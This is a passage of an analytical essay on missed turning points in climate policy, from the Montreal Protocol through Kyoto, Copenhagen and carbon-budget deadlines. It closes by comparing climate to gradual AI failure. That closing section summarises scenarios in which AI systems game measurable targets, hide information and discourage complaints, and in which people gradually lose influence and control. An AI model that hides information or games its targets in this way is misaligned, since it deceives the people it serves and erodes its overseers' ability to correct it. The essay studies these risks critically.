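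The Montreal Protocol is the best argument against Sununu. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and by the time of Noordwijk the industrialised countries were planning to eliminate them by 2000. Diplomats had not expected to get so far. According to *Enter the Earth System*, this success encouraged Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, to promote a similar convention on climate. The protocol also shows that a modest binding target can lead to a much stricter one within a few years, as a firm date at Noordwijk would have needed to.

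Carbon dioxide was a much harder case:

| | CFCs | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources | Refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foams | Almost every use of coal, oil and gas |
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies, of which DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply | Power stations, factories, vehicles and homes in every country |
| Substitutes | Chemical companies were developing them and expected to profit from them | Nuclear power was unpopular, and wind and solar power were expensive |
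| Estimated cost to the United States | Tens of billions of dollars | $800 billion to $3.6 trillion by 2100, according to White House economists in 1990 |

The difference in cost was much more open to dispute than the number of producers or the lack of substitutes. In 1991 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported that the United States could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 30% within 25 years at little expense. The National Academy of Sciences also found that substantial cuts in greenhouse gases would be cheap. Official estimates differed enormously, and Bush's advisers chose the alarmingly high ones.

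Sununu's claim is too strong if it refers to a target date in a declaration, since Bush himself accepted a vague version of that date in 1992 and Clinton accepted a clear one in 1993. The claim is more convincing if it refers to a binding treaty with costly cuts. Such a treaty had few of the Montreal Protocol's advantages, and no large government had yet shown that it could carry out the cuts at home.

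Sununu did not always get his way. In 1990 he and Darman opposed a fund to help developing countries replace CFCs because they feared it would set a precedent for later agreements. The negotiations nearly collapsed. Reilly and the chief executives of important companies in the industry appealed directly to Bush, who overruled his advisers. On carbon dioxide, Reilly had the support of 40 senators and the State Department, but the largest business alliance working on the issue lobbied against him.

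## Whether a different choice would have changed the outcome: Kyoto and Copenhagen

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 offers better evidence than Noordwijk on whether a climate treaty could change the outcome, because it took effect. Some industrialised countries accepted binding emissions limits and others did not, so researchers can compare the two groups.

Some people who call Kyoto a missed chance think governments designed a good treaty and the United States wrecked it. Others think the design was bad and governments wasted a decade or more on it.

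### How the protocol worked

Thirty-seven industrialised countries agreed at Kyoto to cut their average annual emissions of six greenhouse gases in 2008–2012 to 5.2% below the 1990 level, according to Almer and Winkler (2015) in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*. The European Union accepted a cut of 8%, the United States 7% and Japan 6%. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and developing countries had no limits.

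Each target worked as a budget for the whole five years:

budget = 5 × emissions in 1990 × (1 − promised cut)

A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and promised an 8% cut could emit 460 million tonnes over the five-year period. If it emitted 480 million, it had to cover the other 20 million. It could buy unused allowances from another industrialised country or credits from projects that reduced emissions abroad. The Clean Development Mechanism issued credits for projects in developing countries.

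Trio (2024), in *The Kyoto Protocol was not a failure*, prefers these budgets to current pledges under the Paris Agreement, which mostly concern emissions in a single year such as 2030. This makes sense for a stock-and-flow problem, because a budget limits everything a country emits during the period, whereas a country can meet a 2030 target after emitting heavily until 2029.

### The Senate and the American withdrawal

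The Senate approved the Byrd-Hagel resolution 95–0 on 25 July 1997, more than four months before the Kyoto conference. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records that the other five senators did not vote. The resolution was named after Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries over the same period. Governments had already agreed in 1995 that the new treaty would not add obligations for developing countries, so the Senate was rejecting the basis of the negotiations.

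Jack Kemp, a Republican who opposed the treaty, wrote in an article printed in the Congressional Record (1997) that the resolution was non-binding and had 65 Senate sponsors. Some supporters of climate policy also voted for it, including John Kerry, who co-wrote the 2010 climate bill. The vote therefore does not prove that 95 senators opposed every possible treaty. But Bill Clinton, whose government signed the protocol in 1998, never asked the Senate to ratify it.

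George W. Bush announced his opposition to the Kyoto Protocol in a letter to four senators in March 2001. He repeated the Senate resolution's two objections and cited the 95–0 vote. His decision ended American support for the protocol, but ratification had not been under way. A different result in the narrow 2000 election would probably not have changed that, because Al Gore would have needed about 67 votes in the same Senate.

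His decision nearly stopped the protocol from taking effect in other countries too. It needed ratification by at least 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. Without the United States, the others could reach that share only if Russia ratified, which it did in November 2004. The protocol took effect early the next year.

### If the United States had taken part

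*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) examines the final figures for 2008 to 2012. Only nine of the 36 countries that took part fully emitted more than their targets allowed, and all nine complied by using allowances or credits. Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined limit.

Most of that surplus was "hot air". Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours had limits based on their emissions in 1990, before their industries collapsed, so they received allowances for pollution that no longer existed. The political scientist David Victor criticised this arrangement in 2001. Shishlov and colleagues estimate how much hot air and two other factors mattered, in billions of tonnes a year:

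- surplus under the combined limit: 2.4
- hot air: 2.2
- favourable rules for counting forests and other land: 0.4
- reduction in the surplus if the United States and Canada had taken part: 1.0

If the United States and Canada had taken part without changing their emissions, the group would still have met its combined limit with 1.4 billion tonnes a year to spare. The American government could have complied largely by buying Russian and Ukrainian hot air. But American demand would have raised the price of allowances, and some companies would have found it cheaper to cut emissions at home. Participation would therefore probably have reduced emissions somewhat, though the treaty did not guarantee it. With North America included and the hot air and land rules removed, the group would have exceeded its limit by 1.2 billion tonnes a year, assuming the three effects simply add up.

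The climate scientist Tom Wigley estimated in 1998 what the protocol would achieve if every industrialised country, including the United States, met its target. *The effect of the Kyoto Protocol on global warming* (Wigley, 2006) gives his results for three assumptions about policy after 2010. All three assume that developing countries' emissions grow as they would have without climate policy.

| Industrialised countries after 2010 | Warming avoided by 2100 |
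|---|---|
| Return to growth without climate policy | 0.06–0.11 °C, or about 3% |
| Keep emissions at the Kyoto limits | 0.11–0.21 °C, or about 6% |
| Cut emissions by a further 1% a year | About 14%, or 0.35 °C if the world would otherwise warm by 2.5 °C |

In *Multi Gas Assessment of the Kyoto Protocol*, Prinn, Harnisch and colleagues modelled more of the gases involved and found that extending the protocol to 2100 would reduce the predicted warming by about 17%.

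Wigley still called the reductions important as a first step, which is the best defence of the view that the United States wrecked a good treaty. On that view, American participation would have mattered mainly by making stricter limits after 2012 more likely, and perhaps limits for China and India too. His table supports the idea that later policy mattered most, since the last row shows more than four times as much avoided warming as the first. Anyone who blames Bush for a much hotter world therefore has to explain why later American governments would have accepted those stricter limits.

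### If governments had chosen another design

Gwyn Prins of the London School of Economics and Steve Rayner of Oxford thought the non-signatories might have been right, whatever their motives. In their 2007 Nature article *Time to ditch Kyoto*, they wrote that the protocol had "produced no demonstrable reductions in emissions or even in anticipated emissions growth".

In *The Wrong Trousers*, an essay from the same year, Prins and Rayner explained at greater length what had gone wrong. Diplomats had copied treaties on ozone, sulphur pollution and nuclear weapons, problems with a defined and achievable end. Climate change results from a whole way of producing and using energy, over which governments have little direct control. Governments had also tried to create a world market by decree, which invited abuse. Destroying HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, accounted for two thirds of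 all payments through the Clean Development Mechanism up to 2012.

Prins and Rayner wanted much more public money for energy research, more spending on adaptation, and emissions trading schemes that grew from the bottom up. They also wanted talks among the fewer than 20 countries that produced about 80% of emissions. They said the world had "wasted fifteen years", so their complaint starts with the Rio convention of 1992, well before Kyoto.

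The economist Scott Barrett made a narrower argument in 1998, which Almer and Winkler summarise as saying that the protocol did little to deter countries from staying out or failing to comply. Later events supported his argument. A compliance committee could suspend a country from emissions trading if it missed its target, but the country could avoid the penalty by leaving the protocol. Canada, which was emitting far more than its target allowed, announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw.

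Quiggin (2007), in *Prins and Rayner on Kyoto*, objected to their reliance on the Bush administration, which had just convened 16 of the largest polluters. The American record is a problem for their argument, because after 2001 the United States had no Kyoto obligations to distract it, yet Bush did not begin the wartime levels of investment in energy that Prins and Rayner thought a different approach might have produced. To show that Kyoto wasted fifteen years, they would have to show that governments would otherwise have spent those years on something better. They chose not to propose a single alternative, which makes their counterfactual very hard to test.

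Prins and Rayner saw "little or no structural change" coming in Europe and could not see how the European Union would reach its target of a 20% cut by 2020. Trio reports that emissions in the EU, Britain and Iceland averaged about 28% below the baseline from 2013 to 2020. He attributes the reductions before 1995 to the economic collapse in eastern Europe, but emissions fell again from 2005, when the EU began its own carbon market. The recession of 2008 also reduced emissions, so the timing alone does not prove that the treaty caused the fall, but the fall does show that they were too pessimistic about what Europe could achieve.

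### Emissions in the countries that ratified

Simply comparing countries with and without emissions limits overstates the Kyoto Protocol's effect. Trio finds that countries with limits from 2013 to 2020 had cut their emissions to 28% below 1990 levels by 2020, while other industrialised countries had cut theirs by 15%. But governments that already expected their emissions to fall risked less by accepting limits, so researchers have to estimate what the same countries would have emitted without the treaty.

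In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2011), the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that accepting Kyoto limits reduced domestic emissions by about 7%, using data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. Their method relied on membership of the International Criminal Court as a factor that made a country more likely to ratify Kyoto but did not itself affect emissions.

They also calculated each country's carbon footprint:

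footprint = domestic emissions + emissions from making imports − emissions from making exports

Carbon footprints did not fall. Net imports of emissions rose by about 14 percentage points relative to domestic emissions, which suggests that countries with limits were buying more goods from countries without them, an effect economists call carbon leakage. If the estimate is right, the protocol had at best no effect on the world's emissions. However, the data stop just before the five-year budgets began. Also, most countries ratified in 2002, the first year of China's membership of the World Trade Organization, so some of the apparent leakage may reflect the boom in Chinese exports.

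*The Effect of the Kyoto Protocol on Carbon Emissions* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2013) later estimated that the protocol reduced domestic emissions by about 10%, though the estimate had only moderate statistical significance.

Almer and Winkler argue that such results are spurious. Emissions in countries without limits were already growing faster before Kyoto, so a widening gap afterwards proves little. They compared each of 15 major Western countries with a synthetic version of itself, a weighted average of places that had no limits. They chose the weights so that the average closely matched the real country's emissions and economy before the treaty. The gap that opened afterwards was the estimated effect:

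effect = actual emissions − weighted average of emissions in the comparison places

They used either developing countries or American states for the comparison, and preferred the states because their emissions had followed a more similar path. They found no significant and lasting effect in any of the 15, whether they dated the treaty's influence from 1997, from ratification or from 2005. The method could detect a large change, since it did pick up the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland's emissions. The published version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, concludes slightly more cautiously that there is "very little evidence" of a reduction among the major emitters.

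Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a related method but estimated the effect on the ratifying countries together. She found that they emitted about 7% less than they would have without the protocol. Pooling the countries suits a treaty that let one country pay for another's cuts. It also makes a small effect easier to detect, since the ordinary ups and downs of a single economy can hide a 7% change.

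*International cooperation*, an IPCC report chapter by Patt, Rajamani and colleagues (2022), reviews these and other studies. Most find that Kyoto reduced emissions, but the estimates the chapter cites range from 3% to 50%, so no single figure deserves much confidence. Ralph Winkler said in Climate Foresight's *No, it wasn't successful* that nobody will ever have a definitive answer, but that any reductions were minimal. Nada Maamoun said in Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success* that the world would have been worse off without the protocol.

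They could both be right. The ratifying countries emitted roughly 10 billion tonnes a year, so a 7% reduction from 2005 to 2012 would have avoided about 6 billion tonnes in total. If all of it was carbon dioxide, the same conversion as for a freeze in the 1990s implies that the concentration would have been about 0.4 ppm lower. It rose by about 16 ppm in those eight years. This calculation ignores leakage, which would reduce the effect further.

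### What the comparisons leave out

If the Kyoto Protocol also reduced emissions in countries without emission limits, comparing them with countries that had limits would underestimate its effect. Almer and Winkler admit that measuring the total effect would require a twin Earth, identical except that the protocol never entered into force.

Kyoto's most important effect may have been to make clean technology cheaper. According to studies that Patt and colleagues review, Kyoto increased international patent applications for renewable energy, especially solar, even in developing countries that had no emissions limits. It also encouraged governments to adopt policies supporting renewables. The IPCC estimates that the unit cost of solar energy fell by about 85% between 2010 and 2019. Nobody knows how much of that drop Kyoto caused, since Germany and China also supported solar power for industrial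 reasons. But cheap solar power can replace coal in every country and for decades, so even a small contribution from Kyoto could matter more than the 0.4 ppm.

The carbon markets have a worse record. Companies in the EU's market were the main buyers of credits from the Clean Development Mechanism and supported a "gold rush" of projects between 2005 and 2012. One study in the review found that only 7% of projects were highly likely to have delivered the additional reductions they promised. Developers would have built many of the others anyway. Each credit from those projects let its buyer emit another tonne with no matching reduction elsewhere, which increased the world's emissions.

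The projects did train officials and auditors in developing countries. Morel and Shishlov add in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto protocol* that the protocol led to reliable systems for measuring and reporting emissions. The Paris Agreement depends heavily on such reporting because it has no penalty for missing a target.

Prins and Rayner thought the Kyoto Protocol's most damaging indirect effect was political, because it gave the public an illusion of action and so "tranquillised" its concern. This fits poorly with their own account, in which climate change rose to the top of the international agenda in 2006 and 2007, soon after the protocol took effect.

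### Copenhagen

Kyoto's first limits were to expire in 2012, and governments meeting in Bali in 2007 had set the Copenhagen conference of December 2009 as the deadline for a wider agreement. This time, politicians and newspapers recognised the turning point in advance. In October 2009 the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, said that there was no plan B and that no later agreement could undo the damage if this one failed. On the day the conference opened, 56 newspapers in 45 countries published the same editorial, telling politicians that the result would shape how later generations would judge theirs.

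The negotiators did not reach a consensus. A smaller group of leaders produced the Copenhagen Accord, and the full conference only "took note" of it, so it had no formal legal status. The accord still set goals of keeping warming below 2 °C and raising $100 billion a year by 2020 for developing countries, and it called on all countries to pledge action on emissions. Patt and colleagues report that 140 states endorsed it and 85 made pledges.

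The failure of climate legislation in the Senate soon showed how far the United States was from ratifying anything stronger. The bill that the House of Representatives had passed in June 2009 would have cut American emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. In May 2010 Kerry and Joseph Lieberman, an independent, proposed a Senate bill with the same target. In July the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, abandoned the effort without a vote because he could not find the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and ratifying a treaty would have required 67.

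Even without the bill, American emissions were about 13% below the 2005 level by 2019, mainly because power companies replaced coal with gas, wind and solar. In 2020, during the pandemic, they were about 20% below. The bill's failure therefore made less difference to emissions in 2020 than its supporters had feared. The bill would have mattered more later, since its limit for 2030 was 42% below the 2005 level, but later Congresses could have repealed it. The American Institute of Physics notes that Democrats finally passed a substantial climate bill in 2022. That law relied on subsidies, and a Republican Congress cut back many of them in 2025.

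The international talks recovered faster. A year after Copenhagen, governments meeting in Cancún formally adopted the accord's main elements, including the pledges. In 2011 they began negotiating a new agreement, due by 2015. The United States and China announced their plans jointly in 2014, and their compromise on what to expect from rich and poor countries shaped the Paris Agreement. Paris requires every country to submit a plan every five years, and each plan is supposed to go further than the last, but no country is legally bound to achieve what it promises. This weakened the commitments of countries that had limits under Kyoto and strengthened everyone else's.

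If the warnings meant that Copenhagen was the last chance to bring all the large emitters into one agreement, they were a false alarm. Such false alarms are to be expected when speakers call so many conferences historic. Countries got another chance in Paris within six years, and much of the Paris Agreement's content came from the accord that leaders had drafted in Copenhagen, so there was a plan B. Brown was right, though, that the emissions from those six years would stay in the atmosphere.

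A treaty with binding limits for every large emitter has not become possible since Copenhagen. The conference could have been a missed turning point for such a treaty only if one had been possible in 2009, and the Senate's record makes that very unlikely. Governments that wanted to keep binding limits agreed on a second round of Kyoto targets in 2012. Trio calculates that the countries taking part produced 11% of the world's emissions.

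## When the chance closed: the cost of each year of delay

In the six years between Copenhagen and Paris, people emitted roughly 240 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Whether such a delay closes a chance for good or only makes it more expensive to take depends on the remaining carbon budget, which is how much more people can emit before warming passes a chosen limit. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) explains that the idea rests on a nearly straight-line relationship between peak warming and all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted.

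### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year and has a budget of 1,000 billion. If emissions fall by the same percentage every year, they will eventually add up to the first year's emissions divided by that percentage. The cut that exactly uses up the budget is therefore:

yearly cut = current emissions ÷ remaining budget

Every year of delay at 40 billion tonnes takes another 40 billion from the budget:

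| Years of delay | Budget left (billion tonnes) | Yearly cut needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 10 | 600 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 200 | 20% |
| 25 | 0 | No rate is fast enough |

The first ten years of delay add less than three percentage points to the required yearly cut, and the next ten add more than thirteen. For comparison, fossil emissions fell by about 5% in 2020, when governments shut down much of the world economy because of the pandemic, and rose again the next year. In theory the chance lasts 25 years, but few people would still believe in it after 20 years of delay.

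The real closing date depends on the temperature limit. The Global Carbon Project estimated the budgets for three limits at the start of 2026:

| Limit | Budget (billion tonnes) | Years left at current emissions | Yearly cut from 2026 | Yearly cut from 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 170 | 4 | 25% | 2% |
| 1.7 °C | 525 | 12 | 8% | 1.6% |
| 2 °C | 1,055 | 25 | 4% | 1.2% |

The last two columns apply the formula above. The 1990 figures are rough and assume that people emitted about 28 billion tonnes that year and 1,250 billion between then and 2026. A steady cut of about 2% a year, starting just after Noordwijk, would have kept warming to 1.5 °C. The ministers there could not have made this calculation, because scientists did not work out the carbon budget until about twenty years later. Staying within 2 °C is still possible by this arithmetic, and the 2026 figures for it resemble the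 first row of the invented example.

According to Dialogue Earth, UNEP calculated in 2019 that emissions had to fall by 2.7% a year to limit warming to 2 °C, but that 0.7% a year would have been enough if serious action had begun in 2010.

The date also depends on how much risk people accept. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives a budget of 130 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C, which would last until 2029. For an 83% chance, the budget is only 30 billion tonnes, which people will use up during 2026. Scientists also revise these estimates from year to year. People emitted about 42 billion tonnes between the last two estimates, but the figure for an even chance stayed at 130 billion because scientists found that human-caused warming had risen less than they expected.

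UNEP gave up on staying below 1.5 °C before the carbon budget ran out. Anderson (2026), in *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares*, reports that only one path would have stayed within the budget, a steady fall in emissions from 2025 to zero by 2031. Emissions along that path would total about 128 billion tonnes, which fits the budget, but UNEP did not believe such a fall was possible. According to Eos, UNEP's September 2026 report was its first to call the goal impossible rather than just unlikely. Two studies had concluded in February 2025 that the world had probably already entered the 20-year period whose average temperature would exceed the limit.

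The chance to limit warming to 1.5 °C closed when the necessary emissions cuts became faster than anyone thought societies could manage. People can disagree by several years about when that happened, but it was certainly decades after the Noordwijk conference.

### Alternative histories in an economic model

A steady percentage cut is easy to calculate but not necessarily the cheapest way to stay within a limit. In 2020 Benjamin Sanderson and Brian O'Neill looked for the cheapest way using DICE, a simple model of the world economy and climate that economists have used since the early 1990s. They started each simulation in 1970, allowed no climate policy until a chosen year, and had the model calculate the best path from then on. They also ran it with 1,000 combinations of assumptions about factors such as the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide and the price of clean energy.

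In the first set of simulations, warming had to stay within a fixed limit:

| Policy begins | Cheapest path to 2 °C | Cheapest path to 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Emissions grow by 6% a decade until 2020 | Emissions fall by 5% a decade until 2015 |
| 2020 | Emissions fall by 30% a decade until 2040 | Emissions fall by 70% a decade until 2040 |
| 2025 | Emissions fall by 45% a decade until 2040 | Emissions fall by 105% a decade until 2040 |

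Actual emissions grew by 24% a decade between 1980 and 2020. Even if emissions cuts had begun in 1980, the cheapest path to 1.5 °C would have involved removing up to 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2075. Starting in 2020 raised this to 18 billion tonnes a year by 2058. The Global Carbon Project estimates that new removal technologies, which exclude tree planting, currently remove less carbon dioxide in a year than the world emits from fossil fuels in 30 minutes.

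An early start on limiting warming to 2 °C would have required very little at first. Emissions could have kept growing for forty years at a quarter of their actual pace. But this path required net zero emissions late in the 21st century, so it would have helped only if later governments had made the deep cuts. In Tom Wigley's calculations for Kyoto, most of the benefit likewise came from policy after 2010.

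The second set of simulations weighs against the view that the world missed its great chance in the 1980s. Sanderson and O'Neill removed the temperature limit and had the model balance the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. With a 1980 start, the best path only slowed the growth of emissions until around the middle of the 21st century, and in most versions it involved little spending before 2020. The median amount of abatement (effort to cut emissions) hardly depended on the starting date.

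In these simulations, delay still raised the likely damage in 2100 by about 15%, and by 2020 each further year of waiting added about $0.6 trillion to the discounted cost of future damage. The share of simulations that stayed below 2 °C fell from 18% with a 1980 start to 5% with a 2020 start. With the later start, nearly all the successful simulations assumed that doubling carbon dioxide would cause less than 2.9 °C of warming, slightly below Charney's estimate, so they met the limit mostly because carbon dioxide caused less warming in them.

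The starting date has a weak effect partly because DICE assumes that clean energy becomes cheaper on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone buys it, and that decision-makers know this in advance. It then makes sense to wait for lower prices. In reality, solar panels became cheap partly because governments supported them early, so the model probably understates what an early start would have achieved. It also discounts future harm and leaves out politics.

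Another weakness is that DICE assumes damage rises smoothly with temperature, so it cannot represent an ice sheet that starts to melt irreversibly. Economists' estimates of the damage at a given level of warming can also differ by a factor of ten. On the other hand, DICE may require more carbon removal than is really needed to hold temperatures steady, which would exaggerate the cost of meeting a fixed limit. Sanderson and O'Neill also admit that it is debatable whether anyone in 1980 would have wanted the Paris limits.

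Their two sets of results follow from different assumptions about the world's goal. If the goal is to stay within a fixed limit, there is a date after which that becomes impossible. If harm simply increases with warming, each year of delay makes things worse, but there is no final deadline. The climate scientist Andrew Weaver takes the second view of 1.5 °C. He told the Associated Press that it was not "some magical climate cliff", according to Positive News' *We're likely to breach 1.5C*. The second view still has to allow for permanent losses. Anderson notes that even if temperatures later fell, sea levels would go on rising and extinct species would stay extinct.

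### Lock-in

In the model, the economy changes direction as soon as policy begins. Gregory Unruh, in *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000), explained why this is difficult in real economies. Industrial countries developed their fossil fuel technologies and their institutions together, and each strengthened the other. Cheap electricity from coal encouraged people to buy more appliances, which justified larger power stations, which made electricity cheaper still. Universities trained engineers to run the system, regulators wrote rules to suit it, and whole towns came to depend on it for jobs and voted to protect it. A rival technology had to compete with all of this at once, even if it would have been just as good with the same head start.

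The invented budget of 1,000 billion tonnes shows how lock-in brings the closing date forward. Suppose all emissions come from equipment that lasts 40 years, with equal amounts of every age. If people stop building it today and let the existing equipment wear out, emissions fall in a straight line to zero and total 800 billion tonnes, which is within the budget. After five years of delay, 800 billion tonnes of the budget remain, just enough to let the equipment wear out. With any longer delay, owners have to scrap equipment that still works to stay within the budget. After 20 years, they would have to retire all equipment at age 20, so half of it would have to shut down immediately.

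The easiest chance, when people only have to stop building the wrong things, therefore closes after five years, even though the budget lasts for 25. Gordon MacDonald tried to use it in 1979 by arguing against synthetic fuel plants that had not yet been built. Once a plant is working, its owner also has a reason to lobby against closing it.

People can restore a used carbon budget only by removing carbon dioxide from the air, but lock-in can weaken in other ways. Cheaper gas, wind and solar power weakened it in the American electricity industry, for example. In its October 2026 assessment, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints in part, UNEP points out that solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement. Clean technologies also benefit from growing sales, trained workers and politicians with factories in their districts.

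These two changes make it hard to compare 1989 with 2026. In 1989, a government needed only small yearly cuts but had few cheap ways to make them, as the EPA's Stephen Seidel found when he studied a ban on coal. Governments now have much better technology but far less time.

### Last chances

Campaigners, scientists and UN officials have often expressed the shrinking budget as a deadline. Gordon Brown did so before Copenhagen, and many others followed:

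- 2016: Carbon Brief covered that year's UNEP assessment as a warning that the world had three years to save the 1.5 °C target.
- 2017: Seven prominent figures in climate policy published "Three years to safeguard our climate" in Nature. They wrote that the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions rose or even stayed level after 2020, according to Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020).
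- 2018: The IPCC estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052. Newspapers took the earliest date and announced that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe.
- 2019: UNEP warned that the world would miss its opportunity for 1.5 °C unless emissions fell by 7.6% every year from 2020 to 2030, as UN Bonn's *UN Report* records.

The earlier deadlines passed without any event that a newspaper reader would have recognised as the end of a chance. Emissions stayed high and people announced new deadlines. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 10 year summary* (2019) called the previous ten years "in some ways" a lost decade but still described how to meet the 1.5 °C target.

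Yet some of the warnings were better forecasts than this history suggests. At its present pace, human-caused warming will reach 1.5 °C around 2030, twelve years after the IPCC's report. The Nature article's forecast was also about right for 1.5 °C, though too pessimistic for 2 °C. The newspapers' main mistake was to imply that catastrophe would arrive as soon as the time ran out.

The case for deadlines is that hardly anyone feels urgency about a tonne of carbon dioxide or a tenth of a degree of warming. Asayama and colleagues, who oppose deadlines, concede that time is easier to understand and that the "12 years" message helped inspire the youth climate movement. Deadlines also counter the claim that one more year of delay will make no difference, which politicians can make just as plausibly every year.

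Against this, they argue that people may stop believing scientists if a predicted disaster does not happen, and that focusing on a single date distracts from questions such as whether a policy is fair. They worry that declaring an emergency could help justify authoritarian government, and they expect deadlines to alienate people who are not already worried about the climate. Their article is a commentary and does not measure how often any of this happens.

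They did make one prediction that can be checked. In 2019 they wrote that politicians under pressure to meet a deadline might extend it by allowing warming to exceed the limit temporarily, which climate scientists call overshoot. In 2026 UNEP began to measure countries' plans against a path on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C and returns to 1.5 °C by 2100. The gap between those plans and the necessary emissions in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes on the new path, when it would have been 25 billion on the old one. The change of path therefore reduced the gap by more than a third without any country promising anything new, though UNEP had little choice, since the old path began with cuts in 2020 that nobody made.

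Asayama and colleagues also feared a more dangerous extension, in which governments reflect some sunlight away from the Earth. This would cool the planet quickly without reducing the stock of carbon dioxide. It would postpone the problem, which people could solve only by removing carbon dioxide on a huge scale. Overshoot also leaves warming to be reversed later. Anderson reports UNEP's finding that a decade of warming at the current rate could take 50 years to reverse, even on optimistic assumptions.

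Admitting that a deadline has passed also has risks. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, said that UNEP's September report could become "a call to apathy" because it neglected ways to cut emissions. His criticism appears in the institute's *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), which argues that governments could still halt warming by mid-century and bring it well below 1.5 °C by 2100.

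UNEP gave a new deadline on the same day. Its director, Inger Andersen, wrote that decisions "now and in the next few years" would determine whether the world could still get back to 1.5 °C. According to Eos, UNEP expects a return this century to become increasingly difficult if warming exceeds 1.8 °C. At the present rate, the world would reach that level in the early 2040s.

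## How far the comparison with gradual AI failure holds

UNEP can put rough dates on its warnings because scientists can estimate the remaining carbon budget. Researchers who fear a gradual AI failure have no comparable measure. They agree that people can still change course now and may be unable to later, but they disagree about who would have to act and what would count as too late.

### Three accounts of gradual failure

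Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published *What failure looks like* on the forum LessWrong in March 2019. He first observes that machine learning, in which computers improve by trial and error, works best for goals that are easy to measure. A police force can use it to reduce reported crime more easily than to prevent crime. If the force relies on it heavily, reported crime may fall because AI systems hide information and discourage complaints. In his scenario, people at first notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for people to work out, and they hand the job of correcting the measures to AI systems as well.

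Christiano expects people to get richer while this happens and informed observers to disagree about whether anything is wrong. He writes that there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". But he thinks the outcome is settled at some point, even if few people notice. In comments on the post, he said that this part of the story covers the last moments when people could have avoided disaster, and that the period might look brief to an onlooker. He also said that in his median forecast people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

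*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence even if no AI system seeks power. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, companies and governments have less reason to serve people, and votes and boycotts lose force too.

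States funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens' taxes, so they can more easily ignore their citizens. They are a partial precedent for a state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies, which might do the same. A remedy in one area can also weaken people in another. For example, a government that supports everyone who has lost their job to AI protects their incomes but gains power over them.

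In this account, managers, officials and consumers make the choices, and any who refuse to use AI lose out to competitors. Only collective action, such as regulation or an international agreement, could change the direction. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene but admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes it to collapse. In her example, set in 2040, years of AI-generated disinformation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and job losses have left institutions fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents, markets crash, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Historians could date the attack precisely, but preventing it might only have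 postponed the collapse.

Kasirzadeh compares this process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor. She wants a network of regulators to watch different sectors, share what they find and detect when the combined damage approaches a critical threshold. People would therefore have many chances to act before the final shock, if someone could tell where the thresholds were. She leaves setting the threshold values to other work.

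### The argument from climate

The climate record can support a prediction about AI through an argument with two premises about climate and one about AI:

1. The failure to limit warming had no single deciding moment.
2. Certain features of the problem explain why. The harm built up from countless small causes, it appeared late, and many people profited from the activities behind it.
3. A gradual AI failure would have the same features.
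4. Therefore people will name its turning points only afterwards.

The evidence for the first premise is good. A deal at Noordwijk could have kept warming below 1.5 °C only if governments had then taken several harder steps, and staying below that limit remained possible for decades afterwards. But the conclusion is wrong even for climate. Gordon MacDonald warned about synthetic fuel plants before anyone had built them, and Gordon Brown called Copenhagen the last chance before it began. People named turning points both in advance and in retrospect, and were often wrong either way. If there was no deciding moment, a historian who names one afterwards is mistaken.

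*Position* (2026), a paper on AI and the environment, uses a different list of features, the four that Levin and colleagues (2012) gave for a "super-wicked" problem: time is running out, the people causing the problem are also trying to solve it, central authority is weak, and people irrationally discount the future. AI plausibly has all four. They help explain why people put off a solution, but a problem could have all of them and its outcome could still depend on a single decision.

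### Measurement and mechanism

Human influence has no standard unit like parts per million of carbon dioxide, which means the same in every country. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures including the share of national income that goes to workers, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, the share of popular content that people create, and the complexity of new laws. They leave open which thresholds matter.

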